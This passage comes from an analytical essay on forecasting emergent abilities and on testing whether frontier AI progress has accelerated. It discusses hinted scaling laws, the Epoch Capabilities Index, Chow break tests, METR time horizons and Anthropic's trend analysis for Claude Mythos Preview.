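Here $Q$ is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing scores zero, and $C$ is training compute. The curve has the same shape as the one Schaeffer and colleagues derived for exact match in 2023, with compute in place of model size. It can look very much like a jump. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $A$ chosen to give 1% at some level of compute, the score is below 0.0001% at a tenth of that compute, 23% at ten times and 63% at a hundred times.

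The team fitted this formula to models trained with up to 6 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP and used it to predict the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much. The average error was 2.0 points, ranging from 0.5 on the science test SciQ to 5.6 on the mathematics problems of GSM8K. A broken power law with one break and six constants fitted the smaller models slightly better, but its average error on the larger ones was 2.5 points. It had the lower error on half the benchmarks.

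Krajewski and colleagues also tested the usual remedy for harsh metrics, which is to forecast a continuous measure, in this case the loss on the correct answer, and then convert it into accuracy. These two-step forecasts missed by an average of 4.4 or 4.7 points, depending on the conversion formula, while the direct formula missed by 1.5. Accuracy followed the loss closely, but small errors in forecasting the loss grew in the conversion, so a smooth intermediate measure does not guarantee a good forecast.

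These results don't show that anyone can forecast a jump from the flat part of the curve. The team left out every run that scored within 5 points of guessing, because such scores were too noisy, so the fitted models had already started to improve. The largest extrapolation was also less than tenfold. The team reports that forecasts become reliable only above an amount of compute that differs from task to task. The training text matters too, since models trained only on C4 stayed at the guessing level on code and mathematics.

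### Other benchmarks as the measure of scale

If a model family has too few models to fit a curve, a forecaster can include models from other families. But families get different amounts of ability from the same compute, so *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) replaces compute with a measure of ability calculated from other tests.

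They collected scores on eight standard benchmarks for 77 base models from 21 families, and did a similar analysis of models trained to follow instructions, for a total of about 100 models. They then used principal component analysis, which finds weighted averages of the scores that capture most of the variation between models. The first average captured nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together captured about 97%. Within each family, the first average rose in nearly a straight line with the logarithm of compute, but at very different rates. A tenfold increase in compute raised it by 0.52 for Llama-2 and by 0.17 for Pythia.

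To test the method, the researchers chose four BIG-bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent. For two of them, they fitted an S-curve to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2-7B, and predicted the scores of the 30 others. For the two arithmetic tasks, they cut the compute limit to a quarter of that, because too many models below the original limit had nearly perfect scores. They also left GSM8K out of the ability measure. The table gives typical errors, calculated as the square root of the mean squared error they report.

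| Task | Forecast from training compute | Forecast from the ability measure |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 points | 6 points |
| Questions in Persian | 14 points | 6 points |
| Three-digit subtraction | 25 points | 11 points |
| Two-digit multiplication | 35 points | 10 points |

With so many models, the supposed jumps became steep but continuous S-curves. The researchers published their fitted formulas in May 2024. In September they checked them against 20 newer models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and reported that the predictions were accurate. Few forecasts in this debate have been tested on models built after the forecasts were made.

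However, the method predicts one test score from other test scores. To place a future model on the horizontal axis, a developer must either train it and run the standard benchmarks or extrapolate its ability from smaller models in its family. If all its abilities jumped together, the new model would fall on the curve and the developer would still be surprised. The method works best for judging whether a rise on one task is unusual given a model's general ability.

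### Giving small models part of the answer

The methods so far need models that already score above the floor, either on the task itself or on related ones. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) get useful scores from weaker models by making the test easier in small steps. They give each model some help with every problem and call the amount of help the hint level, $H$, where $H = 0$ is the original test.

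The team tried three kinds of hint. Truncation shows the model the first part of a worked solution, so $H = 0.3$ means the first 30%. Masking shows the whole solution with a random share of its words hidden. In both cases, the team removed the final answer so that the model couldn't copy it. Logit mixing uses a stronger model as a teacher. At each step, the team multiplied the teacher's raw scores for the possible next tokens by $H$ and added them to the small model's scores before choosing a token.

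For every model, accuracy rose smoothly with the hint level. The team could then fit one formula to scale and help together:

$$\text{accuracy} = \max\big(F,\; B + (A-B)\,\sigma(\beta_1 C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $C$ is the logarithm of training compute or model size, $F$ is the floor, and $A$ and $B$ are the upper and lower limits of the S-curve. The formula has six constants, as many as a power law with one break, but each model now has a score at every hint level instead of only one.

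The ratio $\beta_2/\beta_1$ acts as an exchange rate between help and compute. Take an invented case with a floor of zero and a top of 100%, in which showing another quarter of the solution helps as much as ten times the compute:

| Training compute (FLOP) | No hint | Half the solution | Three-quarters of the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>19</sup> | 0.03% | 2% | 12% |
| 10<sup>20</sup> | 0.2% | 12% | 50% |
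| 10<sup>23</sup> (forecast) | 50% | 98% | over 99% |

Without hints, both small models would probably get every question wrong on a test of 100 problems. With hints, the smaller model needs an extra quarter of the solution to match the larger one's 12%, so a quarter of the solution is equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute. The larger model scores 50% when it is given three-quarters of the solution. A model without hints would need three more tenfold increases in compute to match that score, which makes the forecast for 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP 50%.

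### The thousandfold forecast

The main test used Delphi, a family of public models trained by the same method using 3 × 10<sup>18</sup> to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. On 256 problems from GSM8K, every model below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP scored between 0.5 and 2%, while the largest scored 25.9%. With logit mixing, the joint formula fitted to models with at most 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP predicted the largest model's score to within 3 percentage points, across a thousandfold gap in compute.

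A standard logistic curve fitted to the same models without hints gave a prediction 13 points too low. Adding models up to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, a tenth of the target's compute, reduced the error only to 12 points. When the team used only the three smallest models, the standard curve overshot instead. Such swings are typical when the data don't determine a curve's midpoint.

The researchers also applied masking and truncation to Qwen and Gemma models on AIME, a mathematics competition, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. Across all model families and benchmarks, the median forecast error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 points without them. The standard curve did worst when fitted to two small Qwen2.5 models, predicting nearly 100% for the 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 12%. The hinted forecast from the same two models was off by 3 points.

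Part of this gain comes from the weakness of the standard curve, a logistic with two constants that was unlikely to forecast well because it was fitted to scores near zero. But the team also tried to forecast Delphi's accuracy from the loss on worked solutions, a continuous measure that can improve while accuracy is still near zero. Fitted to the small models alone, this method predicted scores near zero throughout and missed by 16 to 24 points. The loss followed a curve, but nearly all the small models' accuracies were close to zero, so the team couldn't use them to determine how loss converts into accuracy. Hints avoid the conversion because every score is an accuracy.

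Merely making a test easier is not enough, as another comparison shows. Suppose the researchers hand the model the correct final answer with probability $H$ and otherwise let it try. Its score is then

$$\text{accuracy}(H) = H + (1-H)\,\text{accuracy}(0)$$

Two models that score zero without help now get identical scores at every hint level, so the easier tests add no information. Worked solutions help because models that score zero alone can differ in how well they use half a solution.

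### What the method needs

Forecasting this way requires a correct worked solution to every problem or a stronger teacher model. Logit mixing, which gave the thousandfold forecast, needed both. Its teacher was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that was given the solution and had to split text into the same tokens as the Delphi models. The team had no suitable outside teacher for the Qwen and Gemma families, and teachers from within each family gave poor forecasts.

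The simpler hints are easier to apply but less reliable. On Delphi, when the gap in compute exceeded tenfold, predictions from masking were far too low and those from truncation were far too high. The team averaged the two, which largely cancelled the errors, but this may not work on another benchmark. Delphi models below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP scored at most 12% even when they saw a whole solution except for the answer, so the weakest models could make little use of this kind of help.

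The number of seeds also affected forecast error. With three seeds at nearly every level of compute, the logit-mixing forecasts missed by an average of 3.3 points across nine choices of small models. With only one seed at each level, the average error was 10.2 points. Developers who train each size once should therefore expect errors closer to 10 points than to 3.

The evidence also covers only five model families. Delphi is the only one designed for studying scale, and its largest model scored only about a quarter of the maximum. The researchers knew that score before they made their forecasts. A firmer test would be to publish a prediction for a larger Delphi model before training it.

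### Whether jumps can be foreseen

Wei wrote that he had seen no substantial evidence that a smoother measure predicts exact match, but the GSM8K forecast now provides some. Models that scored almost equally badly on the original test differed in how well they used help, and those differences predicted when a larger model would succeed without it. The Delphi models were therefore improving even while their GSM8K scores stayed flat. This may not be true of other flat scores, but a forecaster can no longer infer from a series of zeros that smaller models offer no evidence of when larger ones will succeed.

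Wei's claim about ordinary extrapolation is much better supported. The standard curve failed to predict GSM8K performance even with models only a factor of ten below the target, and Caballero and colleagues couldn't predict the bend in the four-digit addition curve from the runs before it. The Apple team's accurate forecasts started from scores above the floor. Anyone who watches only the benchmark score will therefore often miss a jump until it has begun.

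Hints might also help predict the jumps that seem hardest to foresee, where a model has too few layers to do all the steps of a task. A model that is given half the steps has fewer left to do, so even a shallow one could show some progress. None of these studies tested this. If small models use hints equally badly until just before the break, the joint formula will fail to predict it too.

The need for known solutions is a serious limit for safety testing, because an attack that nobody has yet carried out has no solution to reveal. When a method for breaking into a computer is already known, a developer can hide parts of it and measure how much help each model needs. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest replaying part of a successful attempt in this way, though they did not try it on agents or dangerous tasks.

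Every forecast also assumes that the larger model is trained with the same recipe as the smaller ones. A developer who changes both the recipe and the scale would have to train a few small models with the new recipe to see whether they also beat the old curve.

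## Whether frontier progress has broken from its trend

Plotting models by release date instead of size can show whether the best available models are improving faster than they used to. Finding such a break in the trend requires a score that stays comparable for years, but many benchmarks become too easy within months. It also requires a test that can distinguish a new slope from a few lucky results.

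### One scale for many benchmarks

The research group Epoch AI maintains the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score estimated from many benchmarks. The method comes from Ho and colleagues, who fit their logistic formula to all models and benchmarks together. Each model has one capability value across all benchmarks, and each benchmark has its own difficulty and steepness. A program adjusts these values until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones.

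The fit can compare models that never took the same test. Suppose every benchmark has a steepness of 1. Model X scores 88% on an easy benchmark, model Y scores 27% on a hard one, and model Z scores 73% on the easy one and 12% on the hard one. By the formula, Z is one unit above the easy benchmark and two units below the hard one, so the benchmarks are three units apart. X is two units above the easy benchmark. Y is one unit below the hard benchmark and therefore two units above the easy one, so X and Y are equally capable.

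The scores don't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving every steepness. Ho and colleagues therefore fix the scale by giving WinoGrande, a commonsense benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1. ECI puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one of Ho and colleagues' units equals about 24 ECI points. Neither choice affects the ratio of two slopes, because changing the unit multiplies both slopes by the same number and moving the zero point changes neither.

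### Testing one line against two

To test for a break, an analyst fits one straight line to all $n$ models and adds up the squared errors, $S_1$. The analyst then picks a date, fits separate lines before and after it, and adds up the squared errors again, $S_2$. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, because they have four constants instead of two. The Chow F-statistic measures whether the improvement is larger than two extra constants would normally bring:

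$$F = \frac{(S_1-S_2)/2}{S_2/(n-4)}$$

If the true trend is a single line, the errors are independent and normally distributed, and the analyst chose the break date in advance, $F$ exceeds 3.8 in 5% of datasets with 17 models.

Analysts rarely know the date in advance, so they usually try every possible date and keep the one with the largest $F$. With 17 models and at least three on each side, there are 12 dates to try. If the 12 tests were independent, at least one $F$ would exceed 3.8 by chance 46% of the time. The tests overlap heavily, so the real figure is lower, but still well above 5%. A search for the best date therefore needs a stricter threshold.

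*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) illustrates how much the search matters. Its benchmark measures how well a model designs AI experiments and learns from the results. The model describes each experiment, and a separate AI system, the same for every model, writes and runs the code. Human experts did the same eight tasks under the same limit of 40 hours on one GPU.

Jaffe and Sherburn score each model against the best expert in two ways. The compute multiplier measures how efficiently the model reaches a given result, so a model with a multiplier of 2 needs half the expert's GPU time. The performance multiplier compares the final results, regardless of speed.

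To set the threshold, they fitted a single line to the real data and created 3,000 artificial series with no break by adding errors drawn at random from the real data's errors around that line. They searched each series for its best break date, as they had searched the real data, and counted how often an artificial $F$ was as large as the real one. The fourth column below is calculated for 17 models and a date chosen in advance.

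| Measure | R² of one line | Largest F | Probability by chance, date chosen in advance | Probability by chance, allowing for the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute multiplier | 0.82 | 26.5 | 0.00003 | below 0.001 |
| Performance multiplier | 0.83 | 7.2 | 0.008 | 0.12 |

Both measures appear to have a significant break if the test ignores the search for a breakpoint. After correcting for that search, only the break in the compute multiplier is significant. A single line explains almost the same share of the variance in both measures, so its R² doesn't reveal this difference. With two lines, R² for the compute multiplier rises to 0.96.

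The best estimate for the date of the break is 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. The compute multiplier doubled every 14.0 months before then and has doubled every 3.0 months since, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months. When Jaffe and Sherburn resampled the tasks and runs, the break fell on that day in 48% of cases and mostly at nearby releases in the rest. The finding of a break depends somewhat on the newest two models, but 82% of the resampled datasets still had one when those models were left out.

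### Smooth curves that look broken

A significant $F$ rules out a single straight line, but it doesn't show that anything happened on the date the search picks. For example, ten models released at equal intervals might score 0, 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, 36, 49, 64 and 81. Each gain is two points larger than the last, so the trend bends smoothly. The search still puts a break between the fifth and sixth models, with an $F$ of 54. The fitted slopes are 4 points per model before the break and 14 after it, a ratio of 3.5.

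Climate researchers have the same problem. Vera-Valdés (2026), in *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends*, proves that if a trend keeps steepening smoothly, a break test with enough data will reject the single line and return a date, even though no sudden change took place. The paper tests for curvature instead:

$$x_t = \alpha + \lambda t + \beta\, t\log t + \varepsilon_t$$

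Here $x_t$ is the temperature at time $t$, $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ describe a straight line, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the error. If $\beta$ is zero, the rate of warming is constant, and if it is positive, warming is speeding up. The formula does not specify a date at which the rate changes.

To find when the acceleration became detectable, Vera-Valdés repeated the test on 432 overlapping periods, each a month longer than the last, and used a stricter threshold to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%. Without that correction, the first significant result would probably come too early. Anyone who reruns a break test after every new AI model needs a similar correction.

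The TasteVal data could also follow a smooth curve. The compute multipliers lie above the single straight line at both ends of the period and below it in the middle, as they would on a steadily steepening curve. Jaffe and Sherburn's evidence that the multiplier's growth sped up is therefore stronger than their evidence that it did so in December 2025.

### The acceleration of 2024

Ho and colleagues identified the April 2024 break, which had a slope ratio of 1.95, using a simpler test with a fixed cut-off for the ratio. To check how reliable the test was, they simulated a decade of progress with hundreds of models and 30 benchmarks, testing each model on a random quarter of them.

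When the simulated growth in capability doubled for all models, the method detected the change within two to three months at a moderate level of noise. Detection took 4.1 times as long on average when the noise rose from half that level to four times that level. The method was much worse at avoiding false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the record.

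Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, an alarm would be weak evidence of one. It would raise a prior probability of 50% to 72%, and a prior of 20% to only 40%. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate. When they added the sparse data from before 2023, the slope ratio fell to about 1.7.

The evidence for a change in 2024 became stronger when Epoch AI used other methods and measures. Its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a fixed date. The researchers fitted each curve to the data up to some point, measured its error over the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. Curves that fit past noise too closely do badly on this test because the error is measured on data that wasn't used to fit them.

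They applied the test to four measures: ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon (the length of task a model can complete), a combined mathematics score, and WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. On ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics score, two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions. Reasoning models write out long chains of thought before they answer, and the first were OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini in September 2024. The line for reasoning models starts higher and is roughly two to three times as steep as the line for the rest.

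WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and Epoch suggests developers haven't trained for this setting. The data also cover only about a year before reasoning models arrived, so the test could easily have missed a change.

The three positive results overlap. The mathematics score includes FrontierMath, MATH Level 5 and a mock competition exam, which also count toward ECI. The three measures with positive results all rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and developers can easily reward correct ones during training. The acceleration is well supported in those fields, but there is little evidence about tasks that are harder to grade.

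Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted each measure almost as well as the two lines, so Epoch couldn't determine the rate of growth. The data don't show whether progress accelerated suddenly in 2024 or gradually.

### What reasoning models changed

Reasoning models brought both a jump in scores and faster improvement. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 a year for non-reasoning models. On its release, o1-mini scored 136.6, beating the previous record of 130.0 by more than a year of progress at the slower rate.

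Reasoning models can't be the whole explanation, though. Between February 2024 and February 2025, the best non-reasoning score rose from 126.5 to 137.6, after rising by only 0.3 points in the year before. Epoch AI also dates the break in ECI to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. But how slow the earlier year looks depends on GPT-4's score, which has a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1. If GPT-4's true score were near the bottom of that range, progress in the year after its release would look much faster.

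These trends use a best-so-far series, which includes a model only if it beats every earlier one. Such a series can retain scores that were high by luck, and it leaves out many that were low by luck. If models have identical ability and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of ten scores will be 2.3 points too high on average, and the best of 20 will be 2.8 points too high. A burst of releases can therefore raise the record even if the new models are no more capable than the old ones.

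Luck of this size is too small to explain the ECI trend, since the record rose 26 points between September 2024 and June 2026. Epoch also checked its results with series that don't rely only on records. One used all the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Another filled in the days between records with a straight line, so months with many releases would not get extra weight. The main conclusions stayed the same.

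### METR's doubling time and the choice of window

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures capability in human working time. It gives models tasks that skilled people have timed and fits a logistic curve to the results. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, restate the formula, which is equivalent to

$$p = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

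where $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the model's time horizon and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the model succeeds half the time. With $\beta = 1$ and a horizon of one hour, it succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

METR then fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date, and the slope gives the doubling time. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, its January 2026 update, the doubling time depends strongly on where the data start. The last two columns below are calculated from the doubling time.

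| Models included from | Doubling time | Growth in one year | What a 5-hour horizon becomes in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | about 200 days | 3.5-fold | 18 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 34 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 86 hours |

If the horizon had always grown at one rate, the three windows should give about the same doubling time, so the gap between them is evidence that growth sped up. But a forecaster who uses only data from 2024 onward has fewer models to work with, and probably chose that starting date because the trend looks steeper from there. Choosing the date this way is another search for a break date and needs the same caution.

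METR has since corrected its estimates, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, but this hardly affects the trend. At a doubling time of 89 days, the horizon doubles 8.2 times in two years. Lowering only the final value by 20% removes about a third of a doubling, which lengthens the doubling time to roughly 93 days.

A more serious limit is that METR considers horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The best models of 2026 have reached that range, so the measure can't show whether progress has sped up again.

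Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to METR's horizons for 15 record-setting models and placed its steepest point at 6 June 2025, which would mean that growth had already begun to slow. The S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. They acknowledge that these errors aren't directly comparable, because METR fits the logarithm of the horizon while they fit the horizon itself. Their method gives the most weight to errors on the newest models, which have the longest horizons. A 20% error is one minute on a 5-minute horizon but 30 minutes on a 150-minute horizon, which counts 900 times as much when squared.

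Later models have exceeded that forecast. A logistic curve levels off at twice its height at the steepest point. METR's January figures give horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025), so a curve that was steepest between those two releases should level off below about seven hours. METR estimates a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

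Ge and colleagues wrote that they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts were and that continued exponential growth was also plausible. They also made a more general point that still holds, which is that several S-curves, each from a new technique, can multiply into something that looks exponential. In that case, progress continues only as long as new techniques keep arriving, and each one may look like a break in the trend.

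### Claude Mythos Preview and the slope ratio

In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's tests and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview. The model scored well above the trend of Anthropic's earlier models on the company's own version of ECI, which adds internal benchmarks to public ones. To measure a possible acceleration, Anthropic divided the trend's slope after a breakpoint by its slope before it. The slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the breakpoint at Opus 4.5, a ratio of 1.86, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, a ratio of about 4.3.

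Why do the ratios differ so much when the new model is the same? Suppose that the model at the breakpoint lies exactly on the old line, which has slope $s$, and that a new model appears $T$ years later with a score $e$ points above the line. The slope from one model to the other is $s + e/T$, so

$$\text{slope ratio} = 1 + \frac{e}{sT}$$

In a later system card, for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a line to eight earlier models, with a slope of 13.6 points a year, and found that Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. The formula gives very different ratios for that surplus depending on the gap, with shorter gaps producing higher ratios.

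| Breakpoint | Days before Mythos Preview | Ratio from the formula | Ratio that Anthropic calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 61 | 3.6 | 4.3 |
| Opus 4.5 | 134 | 2.2 | 1.86 |
| A model one year earlier | 365 | 1.4 | – |

The two sets of ratios don't match exactly because real models rarely fall right on the line. The surplus of 5.8 points, about five months of progress at the earlier rate, is a more useful summary than any of the ratios because it doesn't depend on a breakpoint. But one model isn't enough to tell whether Anthropic's progress had sped up or had jumped ahead once.

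The distinction matters to Anthropic because its safety policy includes a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, roughly enough to fit two years of progress into one. The company concluded that Mythos Preview had not reached this threshold. It attributed the above-trend progress to causes other than AI-accelerated research, but gave no public details of them.

The company's other evidence was mostly about the model's limits. Staff found that Mythos Preview still invented facts and failed to check its own work, and the company judged that the model was not close to replacing its senior researchers. One of 18 people surveyed thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. This evidence makes it less likely that the model itself had doubled the rate of progress, but outsiders can't check the explanation for the extra progress.

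Anthropic uses the trend to rule out a problem, reasoning that if overall progress hasn't accelerated, then AI hasn't accelerated it. The argument fails if something else is slowing progress at the same time. Suppose new ideas become harder to find, which alone would cut the rate from 14 points a year to 7, but AI assistance doubles that lower rate. The trend then stays straight at 14 points a year, although AI is responsible for half the progress.

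Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Mythos Preview was announced and scored 1.0 point above the old trend line, within the normal range of error. This suggests that whatever raised Mythos Preview's score had not raised the scores of all Anthropic's models. The result is weak evidence about whether progress at the frontier has sped up, because Opus 4.7 scored below Mythos Preview and came out too soon after it to have gained much from its help.

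Later models provide a better test. On Epoch's public index, a line from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Opus 4.5 rises by 14.0 points a year. The table shows how far later models were from that line when they came out.

| Model | Release in 2026 | ECI | Points above the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | February | 155.0 | 2.2 |
| Opus 4.7 | April | 155.9 | 0.5 |
| Opus 4.8 | May | 157.7 | 0.7 |
| Fable 5 | June | 162.5 | 5.0 |
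| Opus 5 | July | 161.6 | 2.4 |

If Anthropic's frontier had kept rising at 67.4 points a year from Opus 4.6, it would have reached about 178 by the release of Fable 5. At 28.8 points a year from Opus 4.5, it would have reached 169 by late July, when the company's best public score was still 162.5. The two indices aren't identical and Epoch can't score every unreleased model, but the gap from the first projection is far too large for either limitation to explain. The ratio of 4.3 therefore did not last, though a smaller acceleration remains possible because all five models are above the line.

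### Whether capability has equal units

Slopes can be compared only if a point represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. We can't directly compare the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4 with the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, as we could compare two lengths. A critic can therefore argue that any bend in the trend comes from the scale and not from a change in the rate of progress.

Five hypothetical models show the difficulty. Each has twice the time horizon of the one before it. The final column uses METR's formula with $\beta = 1$.

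| Model | Horizon in minutes | Doublings since the first | Success on 4-minute tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 20% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 33% |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 8 | 3 | 67% |
| 5 | 16 | 4 | 80% |

Progress accelerates when measured in minutes, stays constant when measured in doublings, and speeds up and then slows down when measured in success rates. The models rank in the same order on all three scales, so we can't use the ranking to determine which scale is right.

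ECI's units depend on the assumption that scores follow a logistic curve. When Ho and colleagues replaced that curve with a straight line cut off at 0 and 100%, the fit was just as good, with an R² of 0.868 instead of 0.864, so the benchmark scores don't favour either choice. Yet on the logistic curve, a rise from 85% to 95% counts about three times as much as a rise from 50% to 60%, while on the straight line the two rises count equally.

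The main reply is that separate measures agree. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale is nearly linear in the logarithm of METR's time horizon (R² = 0.85). METR's unit is based on how long people take to do a task, so there is no obvious reason for it to stretch in the same places as a scale built from benchmark scores. Epoch AI estimates that progress on both measures also accelerated in 2024, by 90% for ECI starting in April and by 40% for the time horizon starting in October.

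This makes it harder to attribute the 2024 acceleration to ECI's units alone. But the two estimates differ a lot in size, and both measures rely on logistic curves and draw many of their tasks from programming. An R² of 0.85 also doesn't rule out a bend in the trend, as the TasteVal data show.

The relationship between Jaffe and Sherburn's compute multiplier and ECI changed in December 2025. When they plotted the multiplier against ECI instead of date, they still found a significant break at GPT-5.2. The multiplier doubled with every 15.7 points of ECI before that model and every 4.6 points afterwards.

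ECI has no clear break at GPT-5.2. Across the 13 reasoning models that set ECI records up to June 2026, the fitted slope is 12.6 points a year before GPT-5.2 and 16.7 from then on. The Chow statistic for that split is 1.9, well below the 4.3 needed for significance with 13 models. The ordinary threshold applies because the break date came from TasteVal, not from a search of the ECI data.

The two TasteVal measures diverge in a similar way. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, the performance multiplier rose about threefold and the compute multiplier about ninefold. Between GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, the performance multiplier rose only 1.6-fold, but the compute multiplier rose eightfold. One likely reason is that the last improvements in a long project take the most time. If an expert reaches 90% of their final score after 10 hours and needs another 30 for the rest, a model that ends at 100% of that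 score does only 11% better than one that ends at 90%, but its compute multiplier is four times as high (1 instead of 0.25).

Jaffe and Sherburn chose compute as their unit because it has a practical meaning. Doubling the multiplier has the same effect as doubling the computing power available for experiments. A bend in that measure matters to someone forecasting how fast a laboratory can do research, even if the quality of the final results improves steadily. The bend is much weaker evidence that AI capability in general began to grow faster in December 2025.
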